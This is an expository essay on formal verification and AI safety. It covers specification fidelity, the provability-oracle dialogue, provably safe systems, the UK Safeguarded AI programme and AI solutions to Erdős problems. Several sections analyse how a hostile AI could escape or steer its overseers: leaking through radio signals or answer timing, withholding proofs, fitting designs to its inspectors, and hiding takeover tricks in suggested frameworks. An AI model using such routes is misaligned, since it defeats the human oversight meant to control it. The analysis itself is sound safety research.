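# Choosing which theorems and specifications are worth proving

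## What a proof checker settles and what it leaves open

A proof checker is a computer program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from stated axioms. Mathematicians use proof checkers to confirm theorems, and software engineers use them to confirm that a program behaves as specified on every possible input. In both cases, someone must first choose the claim to prove and write it down, and the checker plays no part in that choice.

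In a common teaching example, a programmer writes a program to sort a list of numbers and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. She proves that her program meets this condition, and the checker accepts the proof. Her program may still return the empty list every time. The proof is valid because an empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order, so it counts as sorted.

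The usual repair is to add a second condition. *Week 9*, a chapter from a programming course that uses Lean (a language for writing proofs that a checker can verify), defines a correct sorting function as one for which, given any list xs of natural numbers,

sort(xs) is sorted, and sort(xs) ~ xs

where ~ means that the two lists hold the same elements, each the same number of times. The empty list now fails as an answer to [3, 1, 2]. A program that hands back its input untouched meets the new condition but not the old one, so the definition needs both. The chapter's English commentary actually gets this last point wrong. It gives the empty list as an output that would satisfy the ~ condition alone, which is true only when the input is empty too. The formal definition is right all the same, and no checker could have caught the slip, because English commentary plays no part in the check.

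The two conditions together form a *specification*, a checkable description of what a program must do, stated in terms of its inputs and outputs. The theorem that a particular program meets them, written in Lean, is a *formal statement*, which is a theorem or conjecture in a language that leaves no room for interpretation. (A conjecture is a mathematical statement proposed as true but not yet proved.) A *requirement* is a condition that people want to hold in the world once a system is running. Suppose a hospital sorts its waiting list by an urgency number that a nurse types in. The requirement is that the patients in most danger see a doctor first, while the specification mentions only lists and numbers. If nurses at one desk use 1 for "most urgent" and nurses at another use 1 for "least urgent", the program can meet its specification while patients in the most danger wait behind others.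 Only knowledge of the hospital connects the specification to the requirement, and software engineers have a formula for how the three must fit together.

### Three questions about one proof

It helps to ask separately whether the programmer's proof is valid, whether its statement says what she meant, and whether it was worth proving.

Proof checkers are very good at determining whether a proof is valid. Everything else in Lean depends on a small *kernel* that only checks finished proofs. The tools that help people construct proofs can be large and full of bugs without endangering the result, because the kernel still has to check whatever they produce.

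The Lean reference manual describes four checks of increasing strictness. The first, which is enough for everyday work, is a pair of blue ticks that appears in the editor once the kernel has accepted a proof. The second lists the axioms the theorem relies on, which exposes any step that someone assumed without proof. The third uses a separate tool to replay the stored proofs through the kernel. The fourth, which the manual calls the "gold standard", is for high-risk cases, including unaligned AI. Someone writes the theorem statement in a trusted environment, and a tool called comparator then builds the untrusted proof in a sandbox, rechecks it outside the sandbox, and confirms that it proves that exact statement.

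Each of the four checks rules out more ways of being fooled, but all of them assume that the formal statement matches what people intended. The manual lists human error in the statement among the issues that remain after the gold standard. A reader in doubt has to read through the statement and every definition it refers to.

The *fidelity* of a formal statement is how closely it matches what its informal original meant. Nobody can prove fidelity outright. *Sort*, a textbook chapter on verifying a sorting program, explains that the original is an informal requirement in someone's mind, while a proof can only connect one formal thing to another. The chapter quotes the computer scientist Alan Perlis, "One can't proceed from the informal to the formal by formal means." It offers a partial remedy, which is to write the specification in two ways and prove them equivalent. Students do this for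 two definitions of "sorted", one that compares neighbors in the list and one that compares any two positions. This would expose a mistake in one of the definitions, but it would not have helped the programmer with the empty list, because an empty list satisfies both.

Experts make the same mistake in less obvious settings. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the common elements of two arrays. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both arrays, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had labeled it "strong", but the empty list satisfies it because it doesn't require the result to contain *all* the common elements.

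An automated test found the fault. The test takes an input with a known correct output, alters the output, and checks whether the specification rejects the altered version. For the first sorting condition, it would start with the input [3, 1, 2] and the correct output [1, 2, 3], drop a number to get [1, 2], and find that the condition still holds. In the full evaluation, such tests found five faulty specifications or labels that human labelers had missed. So machines can help check fidelity, sometimes better than reviewers do. But someone still has to supply the correct outputs, and the test can only catch faults that its alterations expose. Lahiri concludes that the user is the only final authority on whether a specification is correct.

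A checker also leaves open whether a result was worth proving. A proof can be valid and faithful and still concern a property that nobody was worried about. The checker treats a proof that 2 + 2 = 4 exactly as it treats a proof that mathematicians have wanted for a century. A result's *interestingness* is its value as mathematicians judge it, apart from whether it is true, and the kernel does not measure this. Software proofs can also leave out properties that matter. *Sort* openly says that it proves nothing about speed, though speed is often why an engineer picks one sorting method over another.

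### Where people face these choices

Fidelity and worth come up in three kinds of work.

Burtsev, He and colleagues (2026) report in *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics* that AI systems now generate many conjectures, most of them trivial, already known or false, and that human experts choose which to pursue. They call deciding which questions deserve attention one of the most distinctly human acts in research. Their comment article is informed testimony from researchers who build and use such systems rather than a measurement, and it describes the middle of 2026 in a field that changes within months.

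In *requirements elicitation*, engineers use questions and observation to find out what the people who need a system want from it. Those people may not have a complete answer ready. The hospital's staff could easily describe the waiting list for an hour without mentioning that the two desks number their patients differently, because the staff at each desk take their own numbering for granted.

The remaining task is to translate ordinary language into formal language, which researchers call *autoformalization* when a program does it. Lahiri distinguishes autoformalization from the problem he thinks software faces. Autoformalization starts from a complete text, such as a textbook theorem, and aims to reproduce all of it. A request for software is incomplete, so a perfectly faithful translation of it would have the same gaps. Someone who asks for a program therefore needs both elicitation and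 translation, and a mistake in the finished specification may come from either.

These tasks used to concern few people, because few had the resources to prove anything about their programs. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) describes formal verification as a fringe pursuit for decades and expects AI to bring it into mainstream software engineering. If he is right, people with no training in writing specifications will write them as part of their ordinary work.

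### Why AI safety researchers care

A *world model* is a system's internal picture of how things outside the formal language behave, including people. An AI that has one and picks actions for their effects can do a great deal of good. If its goals are wrong, it can also do harm and work out how to hide this from the people in charge. A *domain-confined prover* is an AI that has no world model and reasons only about the formal statements it is given. Its appeal is that it would know nothing about the people it might deceive. In the extreme design, a provability oracle, people learn only whether a checker accepted the proof.

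Kumar and Garrabrant, AI safety researchers at DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the general case for avoiding models of humans in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). Their main argument is about audits. Suppose an AI designs a transit system and people inspect the design before it is built. If the AI has a detailed model of what people approve of, the design may look good because the AI fitted it to the inspectors. A good impression is better evidence of a good design if the AI knows about transport but little about the inspectors. They compare an AI that models its inspectors to a student who has studied past exam papers instead of the subject. They add that if something goes wrong, a system that accurately models human psychology is much better able to manipulate people.

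Theorem proving looks like the best case for this argument, since a kernel checks the proofs and there is no human judge to persuade. But confining a system to theorem proving doesn't isolate it completely from people, because, as Kumar and Garrabrant point out, even abstract puzzles carry some information about the people who set them.

Some researchers had proposed an "Oracle AI", a system that only answers questions and so affects the world only through its user. A very capable oracle could still manipulate that user. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, considered a narrower oracle that answers only mathematical queries. They judged that flaws in such a component are not inherently risky while people use it only for mathematics. Inside a larger, more general system, the same flaws could become dangerous because that system might exploit them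 to give its user answers that are hard to verify. Their reassurance therefore depends on the system around the prover, including whatever chooses which questions to send it.

Kumar and Garrabrant raise the corresponding difficulty with their own proposal. They ask how anyone would make the future better with theorem proving, even if it were completely solved. Someone would have to turn useful tasks into well-specified ones that no longer refer to people, and they found it hard to see how to automate that step without modeling humans.

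### The objection in four steps

Written out as an argument, the worry is this:

1. A proof is worth no more than the statement it proves.
2. Choosing statements well takes knowledge of the world and of human purposes.
3. People can supply that knowledge only at a limited rate.
4. So anyone who wants to use provers on a large scale needs an AI that supplies it, and the confinement is lost.

Step 1 is nearly true by definition in software, where the specification is all that the customer gets from the proof. It is less certain in mathematics, where the proof of a dull statement sometimes contains a method that matters more than the statement. People have to read the proof to benefit from that method, so a design that passes on only the checker's yes or no loses this benefit.

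Step 4 depends on the words "large scale". If a handful of well-chosen theorems would provide most of the benefit, people could choose them by hand and the prover could stay confined. The world model could also sit in a second AI that chooses the prover's problems. This would be *delegation*, meaning that an AI system and not a person decides what to prove. The prover would be as safe as before, but the arrangement as a whole would include the kind of AI that the confinement was supposed to avoid. *Asking the Right Question* (2026), an essay on formal methods as a way to oversee AI, raises a more basic doubt: "Wanting isn't obviously a thing you can outsource." If people cannot outsource it, an AI can at best guess at what they want, and the human limit in step 3 restricts what the whole enterprise can achieve and is not a reason to delegate.

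Evidence from mathematics and software bears mostly on steps 2 and 3.

Step 2 may hold for some statements but not others. Burtsev and colleagues trace research questions either to problems from outside a field or to theories that develop by their own internal logic and aesthetic standards. A program might learn those internal standards from mathematics alone, and a prover could then pick decent conjectures without knowing anything about people. The hospital's waiting list is different, because a program can't work out which desk counts downward from facts about lists and numbers.

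Step 3 is about speed, and the sorting example favors people here. In *Week 9* the definition of a correct sort takes four lines and the proof takes about sixty, so reading only the definition is much less work, even though the reader also has to understand the definitions of "sorted" and ~. *Asking the Right Question* bases its argument on this saving. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, and the essay's response admits to not understanding the construction well enough to comment on the mathematics. If the proof were formalized, people would only have to check that the formal statement is the theorem they meant, which someone who cannot follow the proof can do.

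Making proofs easier to produce might even speed up the choice of what to prove. *theory uplift differentially benefits safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the idea that the hard part of important problems comes entirely before formalization. In a field that already has some theory, researchers could quickly test an intuition by formalizing it, see what follows, and try again.

On the other side, Lahiri warns that AI now writes code faster than people can review it. This supports step 3 only indirectly, because his warning is about code, and a specification is usually much shorter than the program it describes. But if every program needs its own specification, and someone has to read each one closely enough to notice that the empty list would satisfy it, there could still be too many to review, even at four lines each.

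## The provability oracle and the dispute over provably safe systems

The provability oracle comes from a dialogue between two fictional characters, Alice and Bob. Alice wants to build an AI that only answers questions. Bob, who speaks as a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), keeps finding ways it could still do harm. Alice removes more of the AI's abilities until Bob runs out of objections, but by then it can do so little that he sees no use for it.

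### How the oracle loses its abilities

Bob's first worry is that the AI must want to do nothing except answer questions, and that goal is hard to state formally. Alice replies that such an AI must at least be safer than one that acts in the world. Bob asks how much safer, because an AI that could act might protect people from other dangerous AIs, at least for a while. He calls an achievement on that scale *pivotal*. If the question-answering AI is only 0.01% safer, that doesn't justify giving up the chance of a pivotal result. And if people use it to get the code for an AI that acts, they have gained no safety.

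Alice starts adding restrictions. She puts the computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with one radio link to carry its answers. Bob points out that the radio waves leaving the chamber depend on currents in the machine's circuits, which the AI might learn to control. She runs the AI inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about its hardware. He says it could manipulate the people who read its answers. She tells it nothing about people, and he says it could deduce a lot from its own code. She limits each answer to a few bits, each a single yes or no. He notes that it could still send signals by choosing when to answer, so she fixes the timing too.

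Bob then asks what anyone could do with so few bits. Alice would ask which of two policies is the better way out of the danger from AI. A single bit is enough to do harm on a question that important, because a hostile AI could name the policy more likely to put another hostile AI in control. Alice doubts that it could coordinate with AIs that don't exist yet, but Bob is sure it could.

Her last restriction limits the questions to theorems that people fix in advance in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, a standard system of axioms strong enough for almost all ordinary mathematics. The AI looks for proofs and passes them to a verifier, which outputs 1 for a valid proof and 0 otherwise. Thermite then destroys the verifier, presumably so that nobody can read what the AI wrote.

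Bob agrees that this might work. Neither character explains why this bit is safer than the one about policies. The reason is that a hostile AI can name either policy, whatever the truth is, but it can't get a 1 for a statement that has no proof, as long as the verifier is sound. It can only withhold a proof it has found, so people can rely on a 1 but can't conclude anything from a 0.

An AI can gain some influence by withholding proofs if the list of theorems is long. If it could prove 1,000 of them, it could choose among 2^1000 patterns of answers, and so decide which parts of mathematics advance. But every statement it reported as proved would still be a provable one that people had chosen to ask about.

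### The dilemma

Bob agrees that the machine might be safe but says that it is now useless. Alice suggests asking it whether the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is provable. When Bob asks how that would save the world, she says the machine could take mathematics further than people would get in two hundred years. He grants that it would put some fields decades ahead, but thinks his own would gain a week or a month. He says that MIRI's researchers spend most of their time thinking up theorems, and that they rarely have an exact theorem but no idea whether it holds. In the group's whole history, he says, that situation has never lasted more than about seven days at a time.

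So Alice proposes that the AI suggest theorems as well. For example, it might show people the form of a "tiling agent", an AI design that can build successors without losing its goals. This alarms Bob, because an AI that outlines a framework for building AIs, with a proof attached, could hide a trick in the framework that lets it take control later. His group has already found several possible tricks in decision theory, including ways to blackmail an agent or sway it with a tiny chance of an enormous payoff.

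The attached proof offers little protection, because a framework can have the proved property and still be dangerous, much as the empty list counts as sorted. Suggested theorems also carry far more information than the one-bit verdict people get on a theorem of their own. A statement of 200 characters in a 64-symbol alphabet can carry up to 1,200 bits, though the true figure is lower because most strings of symbols mean nothing.

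The dilemma, then, is this:

- If people choose the theorems, a hostile AI can influence them only by withholding proofs. But the benefit is limited by how fast people can think up theorems worth proving.
- If the AI chooses the theorems, that limit disappears. But its choices reach people as detailed suggestions about what to study or build, and a hostile AI can use those suggestions to steer them.

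Bob's conclusion that no version of the oracle is both safe and useful depends on two assumptions: that thinking up theorems is the slow part of the work, and that only a pivotal benefit counts.

### What happens without Bob's assumptions

Bob's evidence about the slow part comes from one research group, MIRI. It was trying to work out basic concepts for reasoning about AI, and in such a field an exact theorem may come only near the end of the work. But Bob also says that some other fields would be decades ahead, which could only happen if they already had plenty of questions ready to be answered. In software, the proof can also be much longer than the statement, as it was for the sorting program.

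Suppose Bob is wrong about the slow part but right to insist on a pivotal benefit. People would then have many theorems to send to the oracle, but at least one would have to make the world much safer from AI by itself. Alice never names such a theorem, and the Riemann Hypothesis clearly isn't one. The oracle's value would depend on whether anyone could find one.

If Bob is right about the slow part but an ordinary benefit is enough to justify the oracle, then decades of progress elsewhere would count fully, even if MIRI gained only a week or a month. The oracle would be a good scientific instrument, worth building if its benefits exceeded the cost of building it. Bob dismisses these gains because he thinks the world has to deal with a particular danger before anything else. Someone who thinks that many moderate improvements in security add up to real protection has no reason to apply his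 test.

If both assumptions fail, the oracle is useful roughly in proportion to the number of good questions people already have. Software is a natural source of them, because an engineer may be content to know that a program is safe to run, while a mathematician usually wants to know why a theorem is true.

### Statements about code and hardware

Tegmark and Omohundro's *Provably safe systems* (2023) supplies the kind of list that Alice lacked. They want powerful AI to run only as *proof-carrying code*, software that comes with a formal proof that it will satisfy a given specification. Secure hardware would block anything else from running. They acknowledge that "don't drive humanity extinct" is a complex requirement to formalize, so they begin with easier ones.

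Their first example is that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. They consider this quite easy to specify, but embarrassing flaws keep turning up in basic programs meant to ensure it. They also want proofs that an attacker can't steal cryptocurrency by breaking a blockchain, and that privacy protocols are secure, including the parts that reset passwords or move an account to a new device. For power grids and other critical infrastructure, they want proofs about each component and about how the components work together.

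There is some evidence that proofs of this sort are useful in practice. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann points to HACMS, an earlier American defense programme. HACMS put formally verified components, such as the small operating-system kernel seL4, on real systems, including a helicopter with people aboard. The components withstood sustained attacks by testers. The drawback was the effort required, which had historically scaled poorly with the size of the system.

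Tegmark and Omohundro divide producing proof-carrying code into four steps: discovering the necessary algorithms and knowledge, writing the specification, generating the code, and generating the proof. They want people to keep control of the specification, with AI helping to make sure it includes every desirable property. They consider generating the code and the proof the two really hard steps. Bob takes the opposite view of where the difficulty lies, but he is discussing a theory whose basic concepts are missing, whereas they have in mind computers that people already know they want to secure.

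Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI* includes a small demonstration in which he and a colleague trained a neural network to add binary numbers. An automated system then extracted the network's method as a Python program, and they proved in the verification language Dafny that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. This shows that the code and proof steps can work for a toy problem. Specification took almost no work here, because everyone already agrees on what addition is.

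Proof-carrying code also gives up part of the oracle's protection. The oracle's users receive one bit, but here people receive and run a whole program that an AI may have written. This gives a hostile AI a rich channel again, and only the specification can close it. Bob's point about timing applies here. A program could sort every list correctly and still leak a secret through how long it takes, because the two sorting conditions don't cover speed. So the approach avoids the dilemma only to the extent that people can specify everything the program must and must not do.

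This can go wrong even when the specification is short. Tegmark and Omohundro mention that for 15 years the code for preventing an unauthorized launch of US nuclear missiles was "00000000". They offer this as an example of poor security, but it also shows how a specification can miss the requirement. The condition "no launch without the correct code" could have been formally proved and held the whole time, even though anyone could have guessed the code.

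Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that their approach is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every model of some axioms has a proof from those axioms. They reason that because computers have finitely many states, if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a capable enough AGI may find that way. This is a good reason to want a proof once someone has stated the property, but it doesn't help anyone find the property, and a capable AGI could also exploit any gap between the property and what people need.

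### Where statements become hard to write

The proposal also covers physical devices. To stop a terrorist who uses AI to design a virus, Tegmark and Omohundro would make DNA synthesis machines unable to operate without a proof of safety. Drones would also need such a proof to fly.

Critics answer that nobody has a proof of this kind for any engineered system in the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the onboard software of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. The resulting guarantee covered bugs in that software, but not the parachute, the weather, or a faulty transistor in the computer. By one analysis, about 80% of the risk of failure on Mars missions comes from sources other than software.

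A proof that a DNA sequence is harmless would need a formal definition of harm and an accurate model of the human body. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The model would also need measurements of the body's starting state, and a map of one-millionth of a human brain takes up 1.4 petabytes. The critics doubt that AGI would solve these problems soon. They argue that an AGI at the level of a human expert might add little to the work of the many experts who have spent decades on such models, and that a superhuman AI might come too late to help with the dangers the proofs were meant to prevent.

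A valid proof covers only a machine's design, so someone still has to confirm that the physical machine has the same circuits and no hidden additions. Users of an online chatbot can't check this, because the chatbot runs on someone else's computers.

Some threats are hard even to define. A genuine photograph can mislead people if someone posts it with the wrong caption, so no one can tell from the photograph alone whether it is misinformation, even with a perfect model of human biology.

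Part of this criticism addresses a stronger claim than a useful system needs. A synthesis machine could refuse to make anything on a fixed list of known pathogens, and proving that it does so doesn't require simulating the human body. But this guarantee protects against less, since the new virus in the terrorist's plan wouldn't be on the list.

Omohundro accepts most of the critics' specific points but draws a different conclusion. He replies that people don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems whose safety can be verified. He thinks the known laws of physics cover everything in ordinary experience. The engineering disciplines have formal models of their subjects, and several are starting to write them in Lean. He also cites experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, which would make verified designs fast and cheap to produce.

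When a commenter asks what he hopes to prove, he says he wants infrastructure that can withstand attacks by AI, a more modest goal than the plan for drones and DNA. A typical proof would show that adversaries of a specified class can't extract a cryptographic key.

This narrower aim is much easier to defend. Another participant in the exchange, who strongly favors proof-carrying code, explains that proving a program will keep behaving as its owner wants, even under attack, is ambitious but within reach of foreseeable techniques. But no one knows how to write a specification which guarantees that the program will never damage anything else, so a faster prover would not help. For example, a series of ordinary requests to an old database server might trigger a bug that nobody knew about. To rule this out, the specification would have to describe the weaknesses of every system the program might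 ever contact.

### Verified tools and general AI

Hatfield-Dodds makes a related case in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He has maintained Hypothesis, a tool that tests whether programs have the properties their authors intended. He says he likes formal verification but objects to the claims some researchers make for it. He sees a substantial difficulty in each of three gaps: between the properties people want and the specification, between the specification and the program, and between the program and reality. A proof that the program meets its specification deals with only the second.

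He doubts that a formal model of the world closes the remaining gap. In his view it only moves the problem, because someone still has to convince other people that the model matches the world closely enough. He would rather those researchers spent their time asking directly what might go wrong and why. He estimates that the DNA proposal would require about a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

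Hatfield-Dodds welcomes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but says it is "not actually a substitute" for working on the safety of general AI. One reason is that he expects machine learning to keep outperforming hand-written or generated code at the tasks it does best, so people will keep using neural networks and someone will have to deal with their risks. Those networks are far too large for current verification tools.

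Tegmark and Omohundro disagree with him about this. They expect AI to extract what a neural network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code that performs just as well. If that works for large networks, developers will mostly not have to choose between performance and verification. The addition program is evidence for their view, but only at a very small scale. Language models store a huge amount of loosely organized knowledge, and rewriting that as code is much harder than recovering the addition method children learn in school.

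His other reason is that as soon as someone releases an AI that only gives advice, someone else will turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and having a robot carry out the answer. A domain-confined prover has no world model, so it can't interpret a question about the best action, but a user could describe a warehouse in formal language and ask for a proof that a certain plan gets every parcel out by noon. If another program keeps proposing plans and carrying out those that pass, the combined system acts in the world even though the prover hasn't changed. Sarma and Hay's reassurance about mathematical oracles had the same limit.

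This weakens the claim that provable safety is the *only* path, because the proofs that people know how to state would not address much of the danger from general AI. A proof about login software is still just as valuable. Bob would probably say that these tools fail his pivotal test, but some of them easily meet the standard that people apply to other security products.

### Who writes the specification

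Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, treat the choice of specification as partly a public decision. They want the specification to express society's criteria for acceptable risk, which "should ideally be determined by collective deliberation". AI may suggest specifications, criticize those that people propose, and find cases where two candidates would give different results.

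They grade specifications from 0 to 7 by how much safety each approach would provide if it succeeded:

| Level | What serves as the specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | The intuitions and preferences of a pool of human judges |
| 2 | A text in ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets |
| 3 | Hand-written formal conditions for limited properties that are fairly easy to express |
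| 4 | A logical formula in which neural networks supply the meaning of some human concepts |
| 5 | A formal specification whose parts AI writes and people audit |
| 6 | Hand-written formal conditions for comprehensive properties that take great effort to express |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything people might want, in all contexts |

The scale measures the benefit of success but not its likelihood. The condition about valid credentials would be at level 3. A formal version of "don't drive humanity extinct" would need level 6 or close to it.

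Level 5 is the most relevant to the oracle dilemma because it resembles Alice's proposal that the AI suggest the theorems, with a human audit added. Dalrymple and colleagues rank it above hand-written specifications for limited properties. Whether it deserves that rank depends on the audit, because people may be able to check each part the AI wrote and still fail to notice that a necessary part is missing.

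Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has moved in this direction. Dalrymple launched it, and Ammann, another contributor to the 2024 proposal, now directs it. In her plan of May 2026, Ammann argues that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions behind them, so people need to understand and audit these carefully. Under the plan, teams of people and AI systems would write the specifications together, moving back and forth between informal intentions and formal text. AI would help people express knowledge that is tacit or spread among several of them, and it would show auditors edge cases and hidden assumptions.

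The groups affected by the system would decide how much risk is acceptable. Ammann wants processes in which they can deliberate, and mathematical bargaining methods that combine their preferences when information about those preferences is incomplete. She would consider this successful if specifications reflect "something defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". These are goals for research that runs until the end of 2027, and the plan contains no results on them yet.

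The programme's practical work has shifted toward cybersecurity. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, so the agency dropped its plan to fund specialized ones. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections over the open internet. ARIA later cancelled a planned funding round for applications that control physical systems. Eight cybersecurity projects are now receiving £22 million, according to ARIA's public programme page, *Safeguarded AI*.

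ARIA attributes these changes to the pace of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks. It doesn't mention the difficulty of writing specifications, but the funding has shifted toward the kind of statement that Tegmark and Omohundro considered easy to write.

One of the remaining physical projects shows the kind of work the harder statements take. A team that wants to use AI in pharmaceutical supply chains interviewed more than 80 people in the industry while building its mathematical models and looking for applications worth pursuing. A better prover would not have given the team these people's knowledge of the industry.

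Under Ammann's plan, a small human team would steer and audit a much larger group of AI agents. The team would see the specification partly through edge cases the AI chose to show, and a hostile AI could leave out the case that mattered. Bob feared this influence from suggested theorems, and here it would affect the people whose job is to catch such problems. Ammann's approach assumes that AI can greatly speed up the work without people having to trust it blindly. She lists how much help they can get as an open question, since that still depends on how aligned and reliable the AI is.

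## The Erdős problems: a list made by people and worked through by machines

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions, and since 2025 AI companies and hobbyists have been running AI models on them. His questions are an exception to Bob's assumption, in his case against the provability oracle, that people think up theorems too slowly to keep such a machine supplied.

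### How the list came about

Erdős put problems in his papers and in letters to mathematicians around the world, and he often offered a prize from his own pocket. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, this might be a token $10 or $25, or thousands of dollars for a problem he considered important or difficult. One prize, of $5,000, is for determining whether a set of whole numbers whose reciprocals add up to infinity must contain evenly spaced runs of every length, like 5, 11, 17, 23. A foundation in Iowa has promised to keep paying the prizes. They are a rough record of what one very experienced mathematician thought worth proving.

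Keeping track of the problems was harder, because Erdős wrote more than 1,500 papers. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), a collection of case studies, describes mathematicians wasting effort on questions that someone had already answered. In early 2023 Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began gathering the problems on a website, mainly for his own use. He hoped that modern techniques would solve many of the obscure ones and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems".

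Erdős sometimes stated a problem ambiguously, and nobody can ask him what he meant, so Bloom also had to work out the most sensible version himself and record that one. A living author can clarify a problem. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Google DeepMind agent solved a problem from a list by the mathematician Ben Green, using real-valued functions. Green then told the team that he had meant complex-valued functions.

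The choice of version can change the answer. Problem 741 starts with a set A of whole numbers for which the sums of two members make up a positive share of all whole numbers. It asks whether A can be split into two parts so that the sums within each part also make up a positive share. Such a share may keep fluctuating as one counts higher, so a mathematician can require it to settle on one value, or use the highest or lowest level it keeps returning to. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that DeepMind's agent found the answer to be no if the share must settle and yes if the highest level is used, while the version using the lowest level is still open.

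### What the campaigns found

Much of the early AI work on the list consisted of searching the literature. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found published solutions to ten problems that Bloom's site listed as open. "Open" meant little more than that at least one professional mathematician had searched the internet for a solution and failed to find one.

Two hobbyists in their early twenties, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, began feeding batches of problems to GPT-5.2 that December. On Christmas morning Barreto announced that it had solved problem 333, but within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had resolved it in a 1977 paper. In January 2026 Barreto and Price obtained a solution to problem 728, and nobody could find an earlier one. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) classes the problem as minor and solvable by known methods. Price says he doesn't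 know enough mathematics to check the solutions. He could still do useful work because Erdős and Bloom had supplied the questions and Barreto helped him find mathematicians to check the answers.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind went through the list more systematically, running a research agent on all 700 problems then marked open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent's own checking step left 212 answers that might be correct. Mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 of these, judging 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 addressed the problem Erdős had intended. The other 50 correctly answered a different question, usually because the team hadn't given the agent the definitions on Bloom's site and it misinterpreted a technical term.

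Feng and colleagues at one point believed that nine solutions were new, but then counted five of the 13 as new and eight as already in the literature. Quanta Magazine later counted four as new and nine as already in the literature. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, warns against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate, because the 13 include solutions found in the literature and nobody had confirmed that all 700 problems were open.

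The new solutions had little mathematical value. The team judged that none amounted to a research paper by itself and that the right expert could have easily solved any of the questions. They concluded that the problems had stayed open "through obscurity rather than difficulty". The longest and hardest part of the project was finding out whether a solution already existed and whether it addressed the intended problem. A proof checker can't help with either task, so making proofs easier to produce had left the experts with more of this work.

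In May 2026 Tsoukalas and colleagues tested an agent that must produce formal proofs that Lean accepts. They ran it on 353 Erdős problems that contributors to an open library had already stated in Lean. It solved nine, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. Two of the nine date from 1970 and concern infinite sets in which no member divides the sum of two larger members. The agent showed that such sets can be less sparse than mathematicians had previously proved possible.

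Adamczewski and Bloom note that the nine statements belong to seven problems, and they consider only four of those problems unambiguously resolved. They also point out that the agent attempted statements the community had happened to formalize, which nobody had selected for their interest. The rate of 9 in 353 therefore gives little idea of how an agent would do on problems that matter to mathematicians.

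### The unit distance problem

The result that OpenAI announced on 20 May 2026 was of a different order. In 1946 Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a unit square give four such pairs, and tilting the square into a diamond made of two equilateral triangles gives five. For large n, Erdős believed that a suitable square grid was close to the best arrangement, so that the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. In symbols, he conjectured that for every fixed ε > 0, the number of pairs stays below

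n^(1+ε)

once n is large enough. Mathematicians generally thought he was right. An internal OpenAI model found an infinite family of arrangements that break this bound for one fixed, very small ε.

Alon, Bloom and colleagues published a shorter version of the proof, together with their individual reactions, in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026). One of them, the Fields medalist Tim Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended such a paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* "without any hesitation", and that no earlier AI-generated proof had come close to this. Daniel Litt wrote that the disproof was the first result an AI had produced autonomously that he found exciting in itself (reported in Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans*, 2026).

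The problem's fame was part of the reason. A 2005 reference book called it possibly the best known problem in combinatorial geometry, and The Decoder cites Bloom as saying that Erdős had offered $500 for a disproof. The method also mattered, because the model used tools from algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics that no one had successfully applied to this problem. Bloom and three colleagues then used related techniques to disprove one version of another famous Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists their paper as one of five follow-ups.

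Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that several of the experts thought a proof that Erdős was right would have been far richer mathematically than a counterexample. Few people had looked for a counterexample, and fewer still would have persisted with such laborious work without some hint of success.

From a provability oracle, mathematicians could have learned that Erdős was wrong, but not the method that the follow-up work needed. A formal proof would also have been hard to read. The conjecture takes only a sentence to state and the model's original argument took 18 pages, but a later formalization in Lean ran to 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to build up a deep result that Lean's library lacked.

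OpenAI, however, found the counterexample while evaluating a model on open problems, and its announcement doesn't include the number of problems the model failed to solve, so outsiders can't calculate the success rate.

### Sorting the important problems from the rest

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, wanted a set of problems against which to count AI's solutions. It asked Bloom to choose the most interesting and difficult of the open problems. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains that he picked 68 of the 652 that were open in August 2026. He required, at minimum, that a human solution to each would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. He roughly estimated that AI had by then solved only three to five Erdős problems of this caliber.

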